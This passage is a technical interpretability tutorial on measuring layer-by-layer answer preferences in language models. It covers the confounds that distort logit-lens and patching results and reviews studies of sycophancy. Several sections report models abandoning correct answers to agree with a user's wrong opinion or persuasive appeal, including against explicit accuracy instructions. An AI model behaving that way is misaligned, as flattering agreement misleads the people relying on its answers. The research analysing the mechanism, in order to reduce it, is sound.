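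These correlations probably understate the effect of uncertainty, because some wrong answers are given confidently and some right answers are guesses. Suppose a model reliably answers 20 of 100 four-option questions correctly and guesses the rest. It gets about 40 right, and half of those are guesses. If it reliably answers 80 correctly, it gets about 85 right, and only 5 are guesses. Guesses make up a much smaller share of the right answers in the second case, so the difference in depth between right and wrong answers will look larger even if the model processes both the questions it can answer and the ones it guesses exactly as it did in the first case.

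This could explain another of their results. In Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, wrong answers settled later than right ones, and the gap was wider on datasets where the model was more accurate. Kim and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that more competent models adapt their use of layers to uncertainty. But the two largest models showed no significant trend, and lucky guesses alone would produce a trend in the same direction. Asking each question several times with the options in a different order would help identify guesses, because a model that is guessing should often change its answer.

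## Confounds and the controls for them

A readout can favour one answer token regardless of the question. Suppose that at some layer it favours A over B by 1.5, and that the content of the question adds 1.0 when A is correct and subtracts 1.0 when B is correct. The readings for the two prompts are then 2.5 and 0.5, which both favour A. Someone who saw only the second prompt would conclude that the model leaned towards the wrong answer. With both readings, the effect of the content can be calculated as half their difference, 1.0, and the bias as half their sum, 1.5.

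### When the subtraction fails

Write $b_1$ and $b_2$ for the bias in the two prompts and $s$ for the effect of the content. The readings are $r_1 = b_1 + s$ and $r_2 = b_2 - s$, so

$$\frac{r_1 - r_2}{2} = s + \frac{b_1 - b_2}{2}$$

The last term disappears only if both prompts have the same bias.

Normalisation can make the biases in the two runs unequal, because it divides each run's vector by that vector's own size. If the vector in the second run is twice as large, a bias of 1.5 in the first run becomes 0.75 in the second. Half the difference is then 0.375 even if the content has no effect. Researchers can detect this by comparing the sizes of the two vectors at each layer. Dividing both vectors by the same number makes the biases cancel again.

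The bias can also depend on the prompt. If one prompt mentions A once more than the other, the extra mention may raise A's score regardless of which answer is correct. Subtraction can't separate this effect from the effect of the content, since both change together. It is better to estimate the bias directly by removing the content and keeping the rest of the prompt. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) does something similar for classification tasks by leaving out the worked examples and comparing the scores of the two label words at the answer position.

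Such biases can also appear in late layers, even though readouts are least reliable in early ones. In the same study, the logit lens showed almost no separation between the two labels in the middle layers of Llama-3, and the bias emerged only in the last few layers. *Benford's Curse* (2025), which studies why models overproduce certain digits, also traces that preference mainly to the final layers. A late rise in a single curve therefore doesn't guarantee that the model has processed the question.

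A bias can also last through nearly the whole network. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* applied the tuned lens to Pythia-6.9B as it labelled sentences "positive" or "negative". On average, "positive" stayed ahead until the last layer. The curve for a negative review would therefore switch to "negative" only at the very end, and that switch may only show the content outweighing a default rather than a change in how the model classified the review.

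### Option letters and option order

In multiple-choice questions, a model's bias towards A has at least two possible sources: a preference for the letter A or a preference for the first option. Moving the correct answer to different positions doesn't separate them. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) put each correct answer in all four positions and found that some models avoided D. As the paper acknowledges, D was always the last option, so the test couldn't show whether the models avoided the letter or the position.

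Separating the two requires printing the letters out of order in some prompts. With two options, four prompts are enough. In this invented example, the letter A is worth 0.5, coming first is worth 1.0 and being correct is worth 1.0:

| Order of the letters | Correct answer | Preference for A over B |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | A | 0.5 + 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.5 |
| A, B | B | 0.5 + 1.0 − 1.0 = 0.5 |
| B, A | A | 0.5 − 1.0 + 1.0 = 0.5 |
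| B, A | B | 0.5 − 1.0 − 1.0 = −1.5 |

The preference for the letter is the average of all four readings, 0.5. The effect of position is half the difference between the averages for the two orders, and the effect of content is half the difference between the averages for the two correct answers. The top two rows, which are the pair from the start of the section, aren't enough to separate the bias of 1.5 into 0.5 for the letter and 1.0 for the position.

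Wiegreffe and colleagues averaged accuracy over all four positions of the correct answer, so a model that always answered A would score only 25%. They also drew separate logit-lens curves for each correct letter. The curves were similar across letters for Olmo 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, showed a fairly strong preference for A at layer 20, but this had largely disappeared by layer 22. In that model, a curve from questions whose answer was A would therefore seem to settle about two layers too early.

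Unusual labels are another confound, because a model can at first give some probability to the usual A to D even when the options use other letters. Like Olmo in the earlier example, Qwen did this when the options were Q, Z, R and X, then switched to the right set at layer 23. The same happened in both models with O, E, B and P. That set is especially risky for a two-answer comparison because B is both a real option and one of the usual letters, so an early lead for B over O might have nothing to do with the question. With the digits 1 to 4, Olmo's probabilities for A to D stayed negligible.

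A plot of Q against Z alone would hide this. Wiegreffe and colleagues also plotted the highest score of any token outside the options, which shows whether the options' scores are competitive with those of other tokens.

### Token frequency

Common words often rank high in early layers, so if one candidate answer is much more common than the other, its early lead may simply reflect this. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* reports that at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the tuned lens ranked one of the ten most common tokens first for more than 75% of Wikipedia passages, while only about a third of the model's final predictions were among those ten.

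The paper interprets the pattern as the model predicting from word statistics before it has processed the context, but the lens could also produce the pattern. When the vector contains little useful information, the lens can best match the final predictions by outputting roughly their average, which favours common tokens. The paper reports checks on the lens that support its interpretation, but someone comparing two answers needs to correct for the early advantage of common tokens whichever explanation is right.

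Choosing two equally common answers does less to control for bias than we might expect. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, one label word was at least 2.5 times as common as the other in 14 cases. The bias favoured the more common word in seven of them, the number expected by chance, so it is safer to measure the bias than to infer it from word counts.

### Decoys and randomised labels

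A readout may also rank the right answer highly only because it ranks every answer of the right kind highly. If the question is where someone was born, all cities may rise together at layer 15, including the right one. Ruscio and Thompson (2026) controlled for this in *On the Tip of the Tongue* by comparing each right answer with up to eight decoys, which were answers to other questions about the same relation. For a birthplace, the decoys were other people's birthplaces.

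The tests covered eight Llama, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 500 factual questions each, and later five Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Three worked examples at the start of the prompt encouraged the models to begin with the answer. A question counted as a failure if another word-like token scored higher at the output than the first token of the right answer. The first eight models each failed on between 358 and 426 of the 500 questions.

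Each token's score was its highest at any layer between 40% and 90% of the way through the network. A failure counted as readable if the right answer outscored every decoy. Taking the maximum for the decoys too matters because otherwise only the right answer would benefit from the choice of layer.

Ruscio and Thompson used three readouts: the logit lens, a version of the tuned lens, and a probe trained to pick the right answer from the candidates. They fitted the last two on 1,500 other questions. As a control, they trained a second probe of the same design on labels that marked a random candidate in each set as correct.

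| Readout | Readable failures, eight main models (%) | Readable failures, Qwen3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23.2–41.8 | 26.8–33.4 |
| Tuned lens | 33.3–42.5 | 33.6–40.7 |
| Trained probe | 27.2–30.8 | 25.1–27.7 |
| Probe with randomised labels | 10.0–14.9 | 11.5–13.5 |

A readout that can't distinguish the right answer from eight decoys still ranks it first one time in nine, or 11%. The probe with randomised labels performed at about that level. In each of the eight main models, the properly trained probe flagged at least 13.8 percentage points more of the failures than the randomised-label probe did.

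The readouts agreed much more closely on how many failures were readable than on which ones. Of the failures that either lens could read, both could read only 36% to 59%. All three readouts could read the same 9.8% to 16.0% of failures, which is more than chance would produce. In Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap was 13.4%, compared with about 5% for three unrelated readouts with the same rates.

The randomised labels don't control for some answers being correct more often than others. A probe trained on the real labels can beat the decoys partly by learning which answers are common, but the control probe can't learn this because randomising the labels removes the pattern. Shuffling the correct answers among questions about the same relation would preserve the pattern and make a stricter control. Ruscio and Thompson note that their control isn't a permutation of this kind.

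#### Splitting the margin

To find out why a readable answer loses, Ruscio and Thompson split the final logit difference into a baseline and an item-specific part. Let $\bar h$ be the average of the normalised final vectors over all 500 questions. For the right answer $a$ and its strongest rival $b$,

$$z_a - z_b = \bar h \cdot (w_a - w_b) + (h - \bar h)\cdot(w_a - w_b)$$

The baseline is the preference between two candidate answers that the average vector would give, and the rest of the measured preference comes from the particular prompt. If the wrong answer has a baseline lead of 2, the right answer can gain 1.5 from the question and still lose by 0.5. Subtracting the preferences on two prompts with the same candidates cancels the baseline.

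The baseline favoured the winning rival in 66.9% to 82.1% of failures, and by 1.1 to 2.0 logits on average over all failures. With an average from unrelated Wikipedia text as the baseline, the share was 63.8% to 75.2%. These shares probably overstate the baseline's importance, because the rival is by definition the highest-scoring token, and tokens with high baselines are more likely to score highest. Ruscio and Thompson caution that the comparison depends on the chosen rival.

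Baseline logits correlated with the logarithm of token frequency at about 0.5 to 0.57, which accounts for a quarter to a third of the variation. This is consistent with the seven cases out of 14 above, because frequency matters across the whole vocabulary but is a poor predictor of the bias between two particular words.

Removing the direction associated with frequency from the final vector moved the right token to first place in only 1.7% to 5.4% of failures, compared with 0.5% to 2.1% for a random change of the same size. In the Qwen3 models, removing the direction did no better than the random change. So a frequency bias can distort a curve without being the main reason the model answers wrongly.

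#### What was missing from the failures

A direct boost to the right answer worked far better. Let $u_a$ be $w_a$ scaled to length 1, and let $T$ be the median of $h \cdot u_a$ among the questions the model answered correctly. Replacing $h$ with

$$h + (T - h \cdot u_a)\,u_a$$

gives the right answer the support that is typical of a success. This put the right token first in 83.0% to 92.2% of failures in the eight main models, against at most 0.6% for a random change of the same size. Lowering the rival's support to its typical level worked in only 2.6% to 7.6%. In the Qwen3 models, the boost succeeded in 47.0% of failures at the smallest size and 85.4% at the largest.

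This experiment requires knowing the right answer in advance, and adding a token's own direction unsurprisingly makes that token win. The result shows how much support was missing, but not why. The right first token usually did not lead to the right answer. After the boost, the eight models' full answers were correct for 30.5% to 38.0% of the failures.

Ruscio and Thompson matched each failure that was readable with the logit lens to an unreadable one in which the right answer had lost by a similar margin. The boost repaired the readable failures less often in all eight models, by 6.8 to 16.3 percentage points, though the difference was clear in only five. A right answer that beats its decoys in a middle layer is therefore not necessarily close to winning at the output.

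They also found questions that a model answered correctly in one format but not in another, between 18 and 45 pairs per model. Copying the last position's vector from the successful run into the failing one, three quarters of the way through the layers, ranked the correct token first in 55.6% to 88.9% of cases. Copying a vector from a different question did so in at most 12.0%. The failing runs therefore lacked support specific to the fact, and the prompt's format determined whether that support reached the later layers.

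### Normalising the last vector twice

An earlier version of *On the Tip of the Tongue* normalised the last layer's vectors twice, a programming error that is easy to repeat. Common software returns a model's vectors as a list with one entry per layer, and the last entry has already gone through the final normalisation. Code that applies the logit lens to every entry therefore repeats that normalisation on the last one.

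Normalising a vector twice can reverse the measured preference, because the second pass applies the learned factors again. Rescaling alone would not change the sign. In the helium example, $w_D - w_B = (0.5, 1.5)$. If the correctly normalised vector is $(-2, 1)$, D leads by $-1 + 1.5 = 0.5$. If the learned factors are 2 and 1, the second pass turns the vector into a positive multiple of $(-4, 1)$, and B leads because $-2 + 1.5 = -0.5$ is negative.

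This error affects only the last point of a preference trajectory, where it can look like a large late reversal. Subtracting one prompt's curve from the other's doesn't remove it, because the code projects both final vectors onto the same wrong direction.

Ruscio and Thompson checked their corrected code by comparing its top token with the model's own on 50 questions per model. The tokens matched 96% to 100% of the time. With the double normalisation, they matched 16% to 88% of the time in the eight main models and at most 34% of the time in the Qwen3 models, with no matches for Qwen3-8B.

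A looser check, such as the correlation between logits, could have missed the error. In Qwen2.5-3B, the distorted logits had an average correlation of 0.956 with the correct ones, even though the top tokens matched only 16% of the time. Most tokens had roughly the right score, but the highest-scoring ones were in the wrong order.

The double normalisation had also supported a false conclusion. In the earlier version, Ruscio and Thompson reported that boosting the right answer almost never changed the choice in Qwen2.5-3B, and they used this to divide the models into two types. The corrected rate is 90.7%, and they have withdrawn the division. The prompts and the set of failures also changed, so the error may not explain the whole difference.

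### Words copied from the prompt

In the helium pair, the prompt ends by repeating the words that introduced the user's opinion. A model could therefore write B by copying what followed those words the first time, whether or not the user's opinion influenced it as an opinion. The logit difference can't show which of these happened.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, measured how much exact repetition matters. Their prompts, which follow a 2024 study by Ortu and colleagues, include "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small gave the true answer for only 5.0% of these prompts. When the second sentence became a question, as in "What company developed iPhone? Answer:", the share rose to 49.8%. The two sets of prompts weren't identical, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

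In Pythia 6.9B, the question form lowered the false answer's final logit by less than 10%, which was enough to put the true answer ahead on average. A modest amount of copying can therefore determine whether a curve ends above or below zero.

Even without exact repetition, mentioning an answer can make a model more likely to give it. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave Pythia models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". They then inserted "not" before the false capital. The table shows how often each model preferred that capital to the true one:

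| Pythia model | "is London" (%) | "is not London" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 160M | 96 | 97 |
| 410M | 89 | 81 |
| 1B | 84 | 68 |
| 1.4B | 47 | 27 |
| 2.8B | 29 | 9 |
| 6.9B | 54 | 23 |
| 12B | 51 | 9 |

In the smallest model, denying the claim had as much effect as making it, so that model's curves would show the effect of the word "London" rather than of what the sentence asserted. In the largest model, most of the effect depended on the assertion. The negated prompt is an imperfect control because, as Zhou and colleagues found, "not" often shifts a model's preference too weakly to reverse it. Some of the remaining errors may therefore come from poor handling of negation rather than from copying.

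A neutral mention, such as "I once lived in London", would avoid that difficulty. For the helium pair, describing the wrong option, as Chen and colleagues did, instead of giving its letter and wording removes the copying altogether. The number of mentions also has to match, because stating the false capital twice instead of once raised the share of false answers to between 85% and 97% in every Pythia model.

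### Prompt length and answer length

Adding a passage to a prompt changes the prompt's length and the distance between its parts as well as its content. Fouilhé and colleagues found that replacing the short false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens supporting it made all 31 of their models more likely to give the false answer. The supporting detail could explain this result, but so could the added length or distance.

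But unrelated text can have a similar effect. When the researchers put 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question, Pythia-2.8B preferred the false capital 93% of the time, up from 29%. When the same text came before the statement, the figure was 41%. Both prompts were equally long, so length alone can't explain the increase, most of which depended on where the extra text was placed.

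The effect was often the opposite in other model families. The biology text lowered the share of false answers by 28 percentage points in Qwen3-4B and by 39 in the 3-billion-parameter Ministral-3 base model. There is therefore no general correction for length, and each model needs its own control, a plain prompt with neutral text of the same length in the same place. It is sensible to try two kinds of filler, because a list of facts about other capitals affected the Pythia models quite differently than the biology text did.

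Wording can matter even more than added text. Qwen3-14B gave the true capital 0.0% of the time in the question format and 95.0% of the time when the question was reworded as "Of course, the capital of [country] is". The paraphrase baseline described earlier therefore matters when measuring the effect of an opinion.

#### The DoLa artefact

Answer length can also produce a false result. DoLa, a method for making models more factual, scores each token by its log-probability at the last layer minus its log-probability at an earlier one, on the theory that factual knowledge emerges in later layers. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) found a flaw in DoLa's original evaluation on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions.

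The evaluation added up DoLa's differences over all the tokens in an answer, as if they were log-probabilities. Summed log-probabilities tend to penalise longer answers, but these differences were positive, so each extra token raised the total. An answer with five tokens scoring 2 each would beat one with two tokens scoring 3 each, by 10 to 6. Some of the true answers in TruthfulQA were the longest options, so the scoring favoured them for their length alone.

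Da Silva and colleagues corrected the scores by applying softmax at every token before adding up. They also built an artificial competitor that used no earlier layer. It took the ordinary final logits, shifted them so that all were positive, and added 20 to each. The table gives the share of the score that went to true answers:

| Model | Ordinary model (%) | DoLa, corrected (%) | DoLa, original scoring (%) | No earlier layer, 20 added (%) |
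|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 40.6 | 52.0 | 61.8 | 61.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 43.4 | 43.9 | 62.4 | 61.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.8 | 48.8 | 63.4 | 64.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 48.2 | 62.8 | 64.3 |

Adding a constant reproduced the apparent benefit of comparing layers. Some of the improvement was real in the first Llama model, but almost none was in the other three. A preference trajectory would have the same fault if it summed raw logits over answers of different lengths. A quick test is to add a constant to every logit, which shouldn't change a sound score for comparing answers.

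### Averages that hide two groups

An average curve can cross zero even if the model's preferred answer doesn't change on any question. Suppose half the questions have a logit difference of +2 at every layer, and the other half drift from −1 to −3. The average falls from +0.5 to −0.5, and a rule based on a change of sign will place the decision layer somewhere in between. Plotting the share of questions on which the model favours each answer avoids this mistake, since that share stays at 50% throughout.

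Dotsinski and colleagues found two groups of prompts in the data of Ortu and colleagues that often give the answer away. Over half of the 10,000 prompts for GPT-2 small concerned vehicles or computers, and most of these were about the maker of a product whose name began with the answer, such as "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". A logit lens result that favours "Honda" at the word "Honda" may therefore reflect the input rather than a recalled fact. On average, the true answer seemed to be strongly present at the subject of the sentence, but this was not the case in prompts about arts and entertainment, which rarely give the answer away.

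The hidden groups also distorted the result of an intervention. Changing two attention heads raised the overall share of true answers from 5% to 46%, but when Dotsinski and colleagues split the prompts by topic, true answers outnumbered false ones in only three categories: vehicles, computers, and internet and telecoms.

Averaging over models can mislead in the same way. Fouilhé and colleagues report that training the Qwen3 base models as assistants made them, on average, 11.4 percentage points less likely to stick to the true author of a book. The changes in the five models were 0.0, +3.4, −7.8, −59.8 and +7.2, so the average drop came from the 8-billion-parameter model, which changed by −59.8 points.

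### Choosing a layer on the data used to test it

If a readout is tested at enough layers, it will look accurate at one of them by chance. If it does no better than guessing on 100 two-answer questions, its accuracy at any one layer will typically be within about 5 percentage points of 50%, but the best of 32 independent layers would reach about 60%. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real inflation is smaller, but not zero. The remedy is to choose the layer on one set of questions and report its accuracy on another set that shares no subjects with the first. Ruscio and Thompson kept their fitting and test questions separate, but they acknowledge that some questions in the two sets may concern the same subject.

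Other settings need the same treatment. Da Silva and colleagues tried nine combinations of layer range and filter strength for each model and reported the one with the highest accuracy on the test questions. For the first Llama model, the best combination raised accuracy on questions with a single right option from 25.7% to 31.8%. The other eight all lowered it, so the improvement needs confirmation on new questions. Because this selection favoured DoLa, the finding that DoLa did not help most of the other models is more convincing.

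A layer chosen for its high score should also outperform one chosen at random. Ruscio and Thompson copied vectors between formats of the same question at the layer where the right answer was easiest to read. This recovered the right token 28 to 85 percentage points more often than copying vectors from a different question. But the chosen layer's advantage over a random layer from the same middle range was only 0 to 22 points, and it wasn't statistically significant in any of the eight models. With only 18 to 44 questions per model, the test could have missed a modest advantage. Still, without the random layer, the first result would have looked like evidence that one particular depth mattered.

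### Checklist

- Compare the last point of each curve with the model's own output, including the top token.
- Make each candidate correct in half of the prompts, and check that the two vectors have similar sizes before subtracting.
- Vary option letters and positions independently, and plot the best-scoring token outside the options.
- Mention the wrong answer equally often in both prompts, and don't end the prompt with a copy of the sentence that introduced it.
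- Add neutral text to the shorter prompt, in the same place as the text under study.
- Test the right answer against others of the same kind, and retrain any probe on randomised labels.
- Look at individual questions and obvious subgroups before averaging.
- Choose the layer, readout and other settings on separate questions, and include a random layer for comparison.

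## Swapping activations between paired prompts to test the readout

A readout can recover information that the model doesn't use, so its results need a causal test. Activation patching does this by replacing a vector in one run with the vector from the same place in the paired run. If the output moves towards the other run's answer, the swapped vector contained something that helps cause the difference between the two outputs.

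### How a swap works

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs. For the helium pair, these would be:

1. Run the plain prompt, where the model answers D, and save the last position's vector after every layer.
2. Run the prompt with the user's opinion, where the model answers B, and record the final logit difference between D and B.
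3. Run the prompt with the opinion again, but after a chosen layer, overwrite the last position's vector with the saved one. Let the remaining layers run as usual and record the new logit difference.

Repeating step 3 for each layer gives a curve over depth. The normalised logit difference, or recovery, puts this curve on a common scale:

$$R(\ell)=\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}(\ell)-\Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}}-\Delta_{\text{opinion}}}$$

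Each $\Delta$ is the final logit of D minus the final logit of B. A recovery of 0 means the swap changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the plain run's preference. In the two-dimensional example from the start, D led B by 2.5 in the plain run and trailed by 0.5 in the run with the opinion. If a swap after layer 14 gives D a lead of 1, the recovery is $(1+0.5)/(2.5+0.5)=0.5$.

In this example, a recovery of 0.5 is enough to put D back in the lead, because the opinion had put D only slightly behind. On a question where D leads by 0.5 without the opinion and trails by 2.5 with it, the same recovery still leaves D behind by 1. An average recovery of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that half the answers changed back. The measure also becomes erratic when the two runs barely differ, because the denominator is then close to zero.

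The direction of the swap matters when researchers patch parts of the model separately. Suppose D wins only if two attention heads both work normally, and the opinion disrupts both. Repairing one head in the opinion run then changes nothing, but disrupting one head in the plain run makes D lose. If either head alone can produce D, repairing one head restores D, and disrupting one changes nothing. This is why Heimersheim and Nanda treat the two directions as different experiments. Copying from the plain run into the opinion run tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the answer, and copying from the opinion run into the plain run tests whether the part is necessary.

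Some studies create the second run by adding random noise to the input instead of writing a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual questions in GPT-2 XL. The recovery had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise but almost none with a real paired prompt, and across several settings the noise produced peaks two to five times as high. They suspect that the noise pushes the model into states it never reaches on ordinary text, which is a good reason to use real pairs.

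### Swaps with a guaranteed result

The next token depends only on the last position's vector after the last layer, so swapping that vector produces exactly the donor run's logits, and the recovery is 1. This happens with any two prompts. For example, a vector from "The capital of France is" would make the model write "Paris" after the helium question. Full recovery after the last layer therefore can't show where in the network the preference arose.

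The recovery is also fixed before the first layer. It is 0 there because the last position holds only the token vector of the opening bracket, which is the same in both prompts. The curve must rise from 0 to 1, and only the layers where it rises are informative.

A flat recovery curve at 1 is a warning sign, because a swap that works as well in the earliest layers as in later ones probably carries over part of the input itself. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) patched vectors from runs with a correct answer into runs with an incorrect one and found average recovery of about 1 at every layer of the small model StableLM-2 1.6B.

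Low recovery is ambiguous for a different reason. Later layers can reread the original information from positions that the researcher didn't change. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) tested this kind of swap with prompts in which two names were exchanged. Restoring the vectors at certain marker tokens before layer 13 recovered less than 5% of the correct description's lead, because those tokens read the swapped names again in layers 13 to 16. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports the same pattern for instructions to avoid a word. Removing the instruction's effect from one position had almost no influence up to layer 17, because later layers could still read the instruction elsewhere.

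### A late override?

The seven models Wang and colleagues tested agreed with the user's wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average, and one agreed 95.1% of the time. A model that guessed at random would agree about 25% of the time.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the decision scores of the two answers separated around layers 16 to 19, and the user's answer scored higher after the turning point near layer 19. Wang and colleagues conclude that the user's opinion overrides learned knowledge in the late layers, first changing the preferred output and then, more deeply, the internal vectors.

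Their evidence for the deeper change is the KL divergence, but they are inconsistent about where it peaks. As mentioned earlier, they report a peak around layer 23, yet they also define the "critical layer" as the layer where the divergence peaks and identify it as layer 32 in the same model. The nine-layer gap matters because they used this rule to choose the layer for their swaps.

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so a swap at layer 32 takes place after the last one and simply replaces one run's output with the other's. Copying the plain vector into the opinion run lowered agreement by 36%, and copying the opinion vector into the plain run raised it to 47%. Wang and colleagues take this as confirmation that late-layer vectors cause sycophantic agreement, but copying the finished answers would produce similar results. When users also described their level of expertise, this model agreed with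 them on 45.8% to 48.7% of questions, so 47% is about what we'd expect. If the drop of 36% means percentage points, about 11% agreement remained. A model would also pick the user's answer about 11% of the time with no opinion in the prompt if it got two thirds of the questions right and spread its mistakes evenly over the three wrong options.

The swap in Qwen2.5-7B is hardly more informative, because it is made at layer 27 of 28 and leaves at most one layer of computation after it. Neither experiment is evidence against a late override or can show at which layer one occurs. Repeating the swap at every layer would have been a much better test.

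### The opinion arrives before the answer

Chen and colleagues ran such a sweep on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They also added a third prompt, which is the most useful part of the design. This label-swapped prompt contains no opinion and swaps the letters of helium and hydrogen while leaving their text in place, so the correct answer is now B. The output therefore changes from D to B in both comparisons, once because the user stated a wrong opinion and once because the model correctly followed the new labels.

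This only works if the model really follows the labels, which is what the four screens are for. A question stays in the set if:

- the model answers it correctly without an opinion
- the model still prefers the right text after the correct option trades letters with each of the three wrong ones
- the model also does so when the texts trade places and the letters stay fixed
- at least one wrong opinion makes the model prefer the user's answer.

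Chen and colleagues then copied the last position's vector from the plain run into each of the other two runs, layer by layer. In Llama, copying it into the label-swapped run had almost no effect up to layer 16, then suddenly restored D at layer 17. In the opinion run, D began to return at about layer 12.

Between layers 12 and 16, the plain vector could restore D in the opinion run but not in the label-swapped run. If it had already contained the letter D, it should have worked in both. More likely, swapping in the vector removed the opinion, and the later layers then found the answer as they normally would. Chen and colleagues call the arrival of the opinion at the last position "opinion registration" and the later appearance of the answer "answer retrieval".

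The label-swapped run cannot show whether the model chose an option before retrieving its letter. If the plain vector at layer 14 already encoded something like "the fourth option", the later layers would convert this into the new letter, and the swap would appear to have no effect. The test shows where the model retrieves the letter, but the model could have chosen the option earlier, possibly at another position, as Wong and colleagues' probes suggested.

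The logit lens passes the test for the answer letter. Chen and colleagues define the critical layer as the last one where the median recovery in the label-swapped run is below 0.1. It is layer 16 in Llama, 17 in Mistral-7B and 27 in Gemma-2-9B, and any threshold between 0.050 and 0.131 gives the same three layers. In each model, the logit lens first gave the correct answer a probability above 0.4 one layer later. The lens does not detect the opinion earlier because the opinion is not yet in the form of an answer.

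#### Opinion heads and retrieval heads

Swapping the outputs of individual attention heads further distinguished the two steps. After the critical layer, heads that mattered in one comparison also mattered in the other, with a correlation of 0.85 between their effects. Before it, the correlation was 0.26, and some heads, which Chen and colleagues call opinion heads, had a strong effect only when there was an opinion.

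The heads were tested with patching and ablation. Patching replaces a head's output with its output from the plain run, which removes only what the opinion changed. Ablation sets the output to zero, which also removes anything else the head does.

| Model | Questions still answered with the user's option after patching (%) | Largest gain in correct answers from ablating one head (%) | Largest loss without an opinion (%) |
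|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5 (4 heads) | 44 | 6 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.6 (10 heads) | 16.0 | 4.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23.0 (10 heads) | 17.8 | 5.3 |

Agreement starts at 100% in this table because of the fourth screen. Four of Llama's 1,024 heads account for most of the effect, which is distributed over more heads in the other two models. Ablations can understate a head's importance. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that other heads sometimes compensate when one is ablated, and cite a case where these backup heads made up for about 70% of the lost contribution.

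Opinion heads seem to do more than copy the letter B from the user's sentence. Eight of the ten strongest early heads in Llama were the same when the opinion described hydrogen without naming it. The overlap was also eight out of ten for trivia questions without answer letters, and when the user objected in a second turn and proposed another answer. None of the ten met the standard criteria for an induction head, which continues repeated text by copying what came next the first time.

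These heads seem to pass on a reference to the user's answer rather than the answer itself. Chen and colleagues copied head outputs between unrelated trivia questions. Copying a retrieval head's output made the wrong answer from the first question noticeably more likely in the second. Copying an opinion head's output had about a fifth of that effect, presumably because the second prompt contained nothing for the reference to point to. The comparison is imperfect because earlier heads may have weaker direct effects on any word.

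The same heads do not explain every kind of pressure. When the user said only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", just four of Llama's ten strongest early heads were the same, and the correlation between effects fell to 0.27. Several of the heads specific to this prompt strongly encoded the model's original, correct answer. Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress that answer, which makes sense when the user has named no alternative. But the evidence is less direct than for the opinion heads, because a probe can't show what a head does with the information it encodes.

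Later training seems mainly to strengthen opinion heads that the base model already has. Seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same in the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, but their average effect was less than half as large in the base version (0.051 against 0.116). The ten strongest retrieval heads had almost the same average effect in both versions.

#### What this changes about the late override

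Most of Wang and colleagues' measurements still hold, but the explanation for them changes. Both studies find that the two answers visibly separate somewhere between layers 16 and 19 in the same Llama model, and the small difference between their results could come from the prompts, the questions or the measure. "Override" suggests that the model first settles on helium and the opinion then replaces it. But in Chen and colleagues' data, no answer is readable at layer 16 in either run, and the opinion has already reached the last position by then, so the retrieval step is biased from the start.

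Wang and colleagues' curves fit this explanation better than their conclusion does. They note that when the prompt includes the opinion, the model never develops a strong preference for the correct answer, so there was no visible preference to override. The turning point near layer 19 is where the opinion's effect becomes readable as an answer letter.

The difference also matters for reducing sycophantic agreement. An intervention on the opinion heads can mostly avoid changing the mechanism that retrieves all answers, right and wrong, which an intervention at layer 19 or later has to alter.

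### Persuasion through the option tokens

In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied longer appeals to logic, credibility or emotion. They tested four models with 4 to 12 billion parameters on 489 factual questions, with nine appeals for each question. Depending on the model, an appeal changed 34.0% to 63.4% of the answers that had been correct, even though the prompt told the model to put accuracy above agreeing with the user.

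In Llama-3-8B, replacing the output of head 24 in layer 17 with its output from the unpersuaded run raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 47.28 percentage points. Doing the same for the next best head raised it by 12.00 points. Chen and colleagues, who studied a different question and a different kind of pressure, also found that retrieval begins at layer 17 in the closely related Llama-3.1.

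An attention head attends to certain positions and copies information from them. Sun and colleagues swapped only the attention pattern, which determines those positions, and kept everything else from the persuaded run. This recovered 42.10 points, or 89% of the full effect. The head evidently copies whichever option it attends to, and persuasion works mainly by shifting its attention to the wrong one.

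They traced this redirection to heads in earlier layers. These heads respond to keywords in the appeal, such as the name of the promoted answer, and change a single feature in the vectors of the option tokens. The later head's attention pattern then depends on this feature. Holding that pattern fixed largely blocked the effect of the earlier changes, which supports this order of events.

This path differs from the one that Chen and colleagues describe, where the opinion travels to the last position before retrieval. The order of the text could explain the difference. Sun and colleagues placed the appeal before the options, so the option tokens could attend to it. In the two-round and base-model versions of Chen and colleagues' prompts, the opinion comes after the options, so the option tokens can't attend to it. If order is the explanation, a last-position swap on Sun and colleagues' prompts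 should recover little before layer 17, because the option tokens would still be affected by the appeal. A researcher who tried only that swap might wrongly conclude that the appeal has no early effect.

Results from the other models show that testing heads one at a time can understate their combined effect. In Qwen3-4B, replacing one head in layer 24 recovered 28 points and replacing another recovered 36, but replacing both recovered nearly 80, more than the sum of the separate gains. Part of the difference may come from measuring probabilities, since the same change in logits can shift a probability by different amounts depending on its starting value.

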